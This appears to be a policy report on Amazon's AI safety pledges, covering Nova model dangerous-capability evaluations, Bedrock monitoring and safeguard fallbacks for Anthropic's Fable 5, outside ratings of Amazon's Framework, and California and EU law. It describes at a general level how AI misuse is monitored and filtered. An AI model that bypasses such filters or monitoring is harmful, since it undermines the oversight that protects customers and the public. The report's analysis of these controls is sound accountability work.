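The January 2026 report covers Nova 2.0 Lite, one of the most capable reasoning models in Amazon's next generation. Its weapons study was far larger, with nearly 800 participants recruited by Nemesys. Nemesys concluded that the model was below the overall threshold, but found "meaningful" uplift for radiological weapons, where the model's help improved the scientific and technical parts of planning an attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for those topics.

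This was an improvement on the Nova Premier evaluation, because the test found a problem below the threshold and Amazon acted on it anyway. However, Krishna and colleagues do not report the size of the effect, how Nemesys compared the groups, or any test of the new filters. It is also odd to call the threshold "overall", because under the Framework a model crosses it by enabling a non-expert to produce and deploy any one of these weapons. Good results for the other three therefore cannot offset a bad one for radiological weapons. Help with planning may well fall far below the threshold, but Amazon has not published enough for outsiders to check.

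Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29 percent on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1 percent. Nova Premier had scored 30 percent, so this ability was not new, but Amazon's 2025 report had not included the test.

The hacking results changed less. Nova 2.0 Lite did 7.5 percent better than Nova Pro on the 40 challenges, mostly on the easy ones, and it often needed guidance. Amazon also tried it on Hack The Box, a service that provides realistic practice networks, first by itself and then with additional context and human help. The testers saw only marginal gains. The report once describes the cyber threshold as enabling a "non-expert", while the Framework's wording is "moderately skilled actor". A model must be more capable to turn a non-expert into a hacker, so this change would weaken the rule. The change is probably a mistake, because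 the report uses the original wording elsewhere.

METR again found that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold, but it based this finding mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied. Amazon also gave METR information about how long it uses a model internally before release, which is relevant to the risk that the Framework's deployment rule does not cover. Amazon writes that external reviewers "concur that the model is safe for public release", but METR's statement covers only automated AI research.

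Amazon published this report after the model became generally available. The company said it would publish others as further Nova models reached that stage, but none seems to have appeared so far.

### The rules on Bedrock

The Framework covers only models that Amazon develops, so it did not apply when AWS began selling Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. AWS also has rules for customers who use Bedrock. Its Acceptable Use Policy, last updated in 2021, bans illegal activity, the promotion of violence and attacks on computer systems, among other things. The Responsible AI Policy of January 2025 adds rules for AI, including models made by other companies. It prohibits deliberate disinformation, impersonating people without their consent, intentionally bypassing safety filters, and using AI to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control. Customers who use AI for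 consequential decisions, such as diagnosing patients or hiring staff, must assess the risks and arrange suitable testing and human oversight.

AWS's service cards also leave some of the checking to customers. The *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* card, for example, advises them to test the model on their own material. The cards help careful customers choose a suitable model, but they don't prevent deliberate misuse.

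Suppose a bank wants Claude Fable 5 to look for security flaws in its software. The bank accepts AWS's policies and any licence terms Anthropic attaches to the model. It must also change an account setting to let AWS store and review its data. Otherwise, Bedrock rejects the request, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

The bank can then screen its requests with Guardrails, a set of optional filters that AWS offers on Bedrock. AWS presents such filters as an addition to the safety mechanisms already in the models. Anthropic's safeguards apply whether or not the bank uses Guardrails. According to AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, if a request triggers those safeguards, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This could happen even if the bank has a legitimate reason for asking, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the aim is to fix it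 or exploit it.

After the model answers, AWS keeps the request and response for up to 30 days. Automated systems scan them for abuse, and AWS staff may read anything the systems flag. Most models on Bedrock don't require human review. Anthropic sets stricter rules for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, because some kinds of misuse become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives 30 days as the minimum retention period, while AWS gives it as the maximum. Anthropic added its newest public model, Fable 5.2, to the list in November 2026.

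If AWS suspects a violation, it may ask the bank for an explanation, and it may suspend the bank's access if the bank breaks the rules or does not reply. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes customers responsible for what they and their users put into Bedrock and what they generate with it. The Responsible AI Policy also makes them responsible for their decisions and actions. So Anthropic is responsible for the model's built-in safeguards, AWS for monitoring how people use the model on Bedrock, and the bank for its own conduct.

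AWS did not do all of this monitoring at first. When Fable 5 came out in June, customers had to let AWS send their requests and the responses to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that data had stayed within AWS for every earlier model. By September, AWS was doing the review itself and no longer shared the content with Anthropic. This better protects customers' confidentiality, but AWS now has to recognise patterns of misuse in a model it did not build.

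Until 31 December 2026, a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets eligible AWS customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 internally with no data retention. The longer-term plan is for these businesses to keep the data in their own AWS accounts, under their own encryption keys, with automated checks and no required human review.

The arrangement also depends on where the bank buys the model. AWS sells a second product, Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. Under the terms in force in May 2026, AWS passes the customer's data to Anthropic, which processes it outside AWS under its own policies. AWS mainly handles billing and access for this product.

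None of these policies sets a level of danger at which AWS would refuse to sell another company's model. AWS has made that kind of judgement at least once. When Fable 5 was about to return to Bedrock after the export controls, Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, wrote that Amazon's red team had worked with Anthropic to improve the model's protections. She believed the model would now be useful without giving adversaries "significant new security capabilities". Her standard is close to the Framework's test for hacking, but the policies do not require AWS to apply that test to the next model it sells for another company.

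## Do outsiders think Amazon has kept its pledges?

Outside researchers mostly rank Amazon in the middle of the large AI developers, behind OpenAI and Anthropic. They rely almost entirely on what the companies publish, so a low score can mean either that Amazon does something badly or that it does it well but hasn't disclosed it.

### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check, scoring 16 companies on the 30 yes-or-no indicators they had drawn from the eight commitments. They used only what each company had disclosed itself by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. On average, the companies met about 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only in July 2024.

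Amazon met 20 of the 30, or 67 percent, which tied it with Meta for fifth place behind OpenAI, Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, and no other company scored above 53 percent.

| Commitment | Amazon | Average of 16 companies | Where Amazon missed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 1 of 3 | 35% | External red-teaming; covering every listed risk |
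| 2. Information sharing | 3 of 4 | 53% | Sharing with government |
| 3. Model weight security | 1 of 3 | 23% | Insider-threat programme; limiting access to relevant staff |
| 4. Reporting by outsiders | 1 of 2 | 34% | A bounty or prize aimed at its own models |
| 5. Watermarking | 4 of 4 | 92% | None |
| 6. Public reporting | 6 of 7 | 64% | Results of adversarial testing |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | 55% | Empowering trust and safety teams |
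| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 1 of 3 | 35% | Supporting research on them; helping citizens understand AI |

Wang and colleagues split the commitment on model weight security, for example, into three questions: whether the company keeps its weights in a secure environment, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. Amazon earned the first point because it had described how AWS protects model weights. It missed the other two because the researchers did not count good cloud security in general, and they found no evidence that Amazon had an insider-threat programme specific to Nova or that only the relevant staff could reach the weights.

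Amazon's one point out of three was still more than most companies scored. According to the paper's text, 11 companies scored zero on this commitment and the average was 17 percent. Its tables give Palantir full marks, which would lower the number of zeros to ten and raise the average to 23 percent, but wouldn't change Amazon's score.

A zero on an indicator means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that Amazon broke its promise. For example, a company of Amazon's size very likely has a programme for catching insiders who steal secrets, but it has an obvious reason not to describe it in detail.

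Some of the individual scores are debatable. Amazon had opened its existing bug-bounty programme to AI systems, which on a plain reading fulfils all of commitment 4, but it got half marks because Wang and colleagues scored the commitment's two options separately. They also found no relevant evidence of external red-teaming, although elsewhere in the same scoresheet they note that Amazon reported using external red-teamers. Their rule required a company to describe what the outside team did.

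The scoring was generous in other places. All three of Amazon's points for information sharing came from belonging to the Frontier Model Forum and to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, not from any known case of Amazon sharing information. Amazon also got the point for watermarking audio because Nova did not produce audio at the time.

The cut-off date matters more than any of these, because it came before Amazon published its Framework and its evaluation of Nova Premier. The evaluation named outside assessors, explained what they did and reported results, so it would probably earn Amazon the points for external red-teaming and for reporting adversarial tests, bringing its score to 22 of 30. Its rank might not change, because other companies have also published more since then.

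Amazon would find it harder to earn the missing point for sharing information with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned it, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Wang and colleagues required a sustained channel, so Jassy's phone call about Fable 5 in June 2026 would not have been enough.

Other critics reached similar conclusions earlier with less data. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the July 2023 announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch said that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. The article's examples of weak compliance involve OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, not Amazon. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, also complained there that outsiders did not know the results of the companies' red-teaming.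 That complaint did apply to Amazon, and was the one point it missed on public reporting.

### Ratings of the Framework

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised, first of all, to publish a safety framework. Amazon published its Framework in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, so it apparently met the deadline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts Amazon among twelve companies that kept this promise and lists six others, including Mistral and Inflection, that made it but did not keep it.

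In December 2025, METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine common elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights, a schedule for evaluations and some form of accountability. Amazon's Framework had eight. It lacked conditions for halting a model's development, as opposed to its deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had all nine.

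METR recorded only whether each element was present, not how good it was. But the missing element is the clearest shortfall against the Seoul text in any of these assessments, because Amazon's promise there covered development as well. The gap has had no known practical effect so far, since Amazon reports that none of the Nova models it has evaluated crossed a threshold.

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI went further and graded the frameworks. They scored each one from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments earned more than phrases like "we may consider". Amazon scored 18 percent overall, the same as Microsoft and the median. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent.

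These scores are very low partly because the standard is very demanding. A company that copied the best practice from every competitor would have scored only 54 percent. The comparison between companies is therefore more informative than the raw score, and it puts Amazon behind Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so G42's third place warrants some caution.

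Amazon scored 11 percent for identifying risks, 16 percent for analysing them, 23 percent for treating them and 21 percent for governance. Like almost every other company, it had no real process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already listed. It described safeguards against misuse, such as refusals and monitoring of outputs, but did not explain which ones would apply at which level of capability. Amazon and seven other companies got no credit for having a senior executive dedicated to risk.

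However, Amazon had the best score of the twelve on protecting models from theft, at 74 percent. Its Framework spends nearly three pages on security and names specific encryption standards. Amazon also scored highest for showing that its protections work, because it verifies some of them with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how a system behaves. Wang and colleagues had earlier given Amazon one point out of three for protecting models from theft. The two results are compatible because the Framework came out after the earlier study's cut-off.

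Stelling and colleagues graded companies' documents, not their conduct. A company that ignored its own detailed document would score well, while one with excellent internal practices would score badly if its document was short. The researchers also did not judge whether the thresholds were sensible. Amazon's 18 percent is therefore mainly evidence that its Framework gives outsiders little to hold it to.

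### Transparency and safety indexes

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have graded Amazon three times in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which counts how many of 100 pieces of information a developer discloses about its main model and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amazon scored 12 in 2023, the lowest score in the index's history. Its score rose to 41 in 2024 and fell to 39 in 2025. The average company scored 37, 58 and 40 in those years.

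Much of the jump in 2024 may reflect a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and many disclosed information for the first time. The 2025 edition then replaced more than half of the indicators and made several others stricter, so Amazon's small decline that year does not show that it became more secretive. Amazon moved from well below the average to about level with it mainly because other companies' scores fell much further, with Meta losing 29 points and OpenAI 14.

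The 2025 score covers Nova Premier. Amazon got full marks for helping customers and developers guard against misuse, and 80 percent for disclosing its acceptable use policy and how it enforces that policy. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed how many outside users had special access to their models. But Amazon scored zero on the properties of its training data, on basic facts about the model such as its size and architecture, and on the model's impact after release. Only four of the 13 companies earned the point for evaluating risks before release and publishing the results at release, and Amazon was not one of them.

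Amazon wrote its own report for the index, and Wan and colleagues gave every company a week to respond to its initial scores. Corrections and new disclosures at that stage raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The best-known scorecard on AI safety, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), does not cover Amazon. The Summer 2026 edition grades Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. Amazon avoids some scrutiny by being left out, though its omission is not a verdict on its safety. For example, the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause if a model became too dangerous, whereas Amazon's Framework never contained a pledge to pause development.

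### Amazon's own account

Amazon describes its record more favourably. In its July 2024 post, it reported "significant progress" on responsible deployment, transparency and information sharing between companies and government. Besides the features and papers that Zapolsky counted, it cited invisible watermarks in an image generator, more than ten AI Service Cards, and tens of thousands of hours of staff training.

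Of Amazon's claims, the one about sharing information with government conflicts most directly with the outside scores. In its post, Amazon cites the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, which tests models and writes guidelines. Wang and colleagues accepted the consortium as a forum for developing standards but not as a channel to government, because they found no evidence that companies used it to pass on anything that was not already public. Their reading seems right on the evidence available at the time, since a company can join a forum without sharing information with it.

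By the autumn of 2025 Amazon was reporting more work on its pledges. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company says it works with specialist firms and academics to red-team its models for weapons risks, and that its image, video and speech models carry watermarks. If its speech models do carry them, Amazon has now earned the audio point that it originally got by default.

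Amazon was less forthcoming in the report about insider threats. Companies filling in the form had to say whether they have a programme to detect them. Amazon did not answer yes or no and referred readers to the security sections of its Framework.

It is unclear whether Amazon has publicly disputed the scores from Wang and colleagues or from Stelling and colleagues. Its executives have praised the commitments. Transformer quoted Kellogg, the AWS policy executive, as saying in 2024 that they had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers and governments.

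### Duties under California and EU law

Some of Amazon's voluntary promises now overlap with law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, although National Law Review notes that some provisions start a year later. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB 53*, the developers it covers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before they make a new frontier model available, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents to that office. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers.

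Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that a large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any third parties. If SB 53 covers a future Nova model, Amazon will have to publish at least a summary before release, whereas with Nova 2.0 Lite it did so afterwards. The summary could appear in a model card.

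The law also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, which would make Amazon's voluntary document enforceable. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A million dollars is trivial for Amazon, so the embarrassment of an official finding would probably matter more. Vague wording also protects the company. Its Framework does not say how much uplift is "material," so it would be difficult to prove that Amazon had wrongly released a model that gives "material uplift."

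Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Nova is above the law's computing threshold, because Amazon has not disclosed how much computing power it used to train it. In the 2025 transparency index, only IBM and the AI company Writer disclosed this figure for their final training run.

Amazon has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of rules that helps developers comply with the binding AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported that it was among the first 26 signatories, which the European Commission announced on 1 August 2025. Amazon signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and says it will focus on checking whether they follow the code.

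The safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, is stricter than Amazon's Framework in at least one respect. In a passage that METR quotes, it requires developers to define "measurable" levels of risk. Amazon defines its thresholds only in words. An evaluator could perhaps measure them, but Amazon would have to explain how.

It is unclear whether any regulator has found Amazon in breach of either law. Regulators have had little time to look. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) describes a timetable under which the Commission could enforce the EU rules only from August 2026 for new models, and only from August 2027 for models already on the market when the rules took effect.
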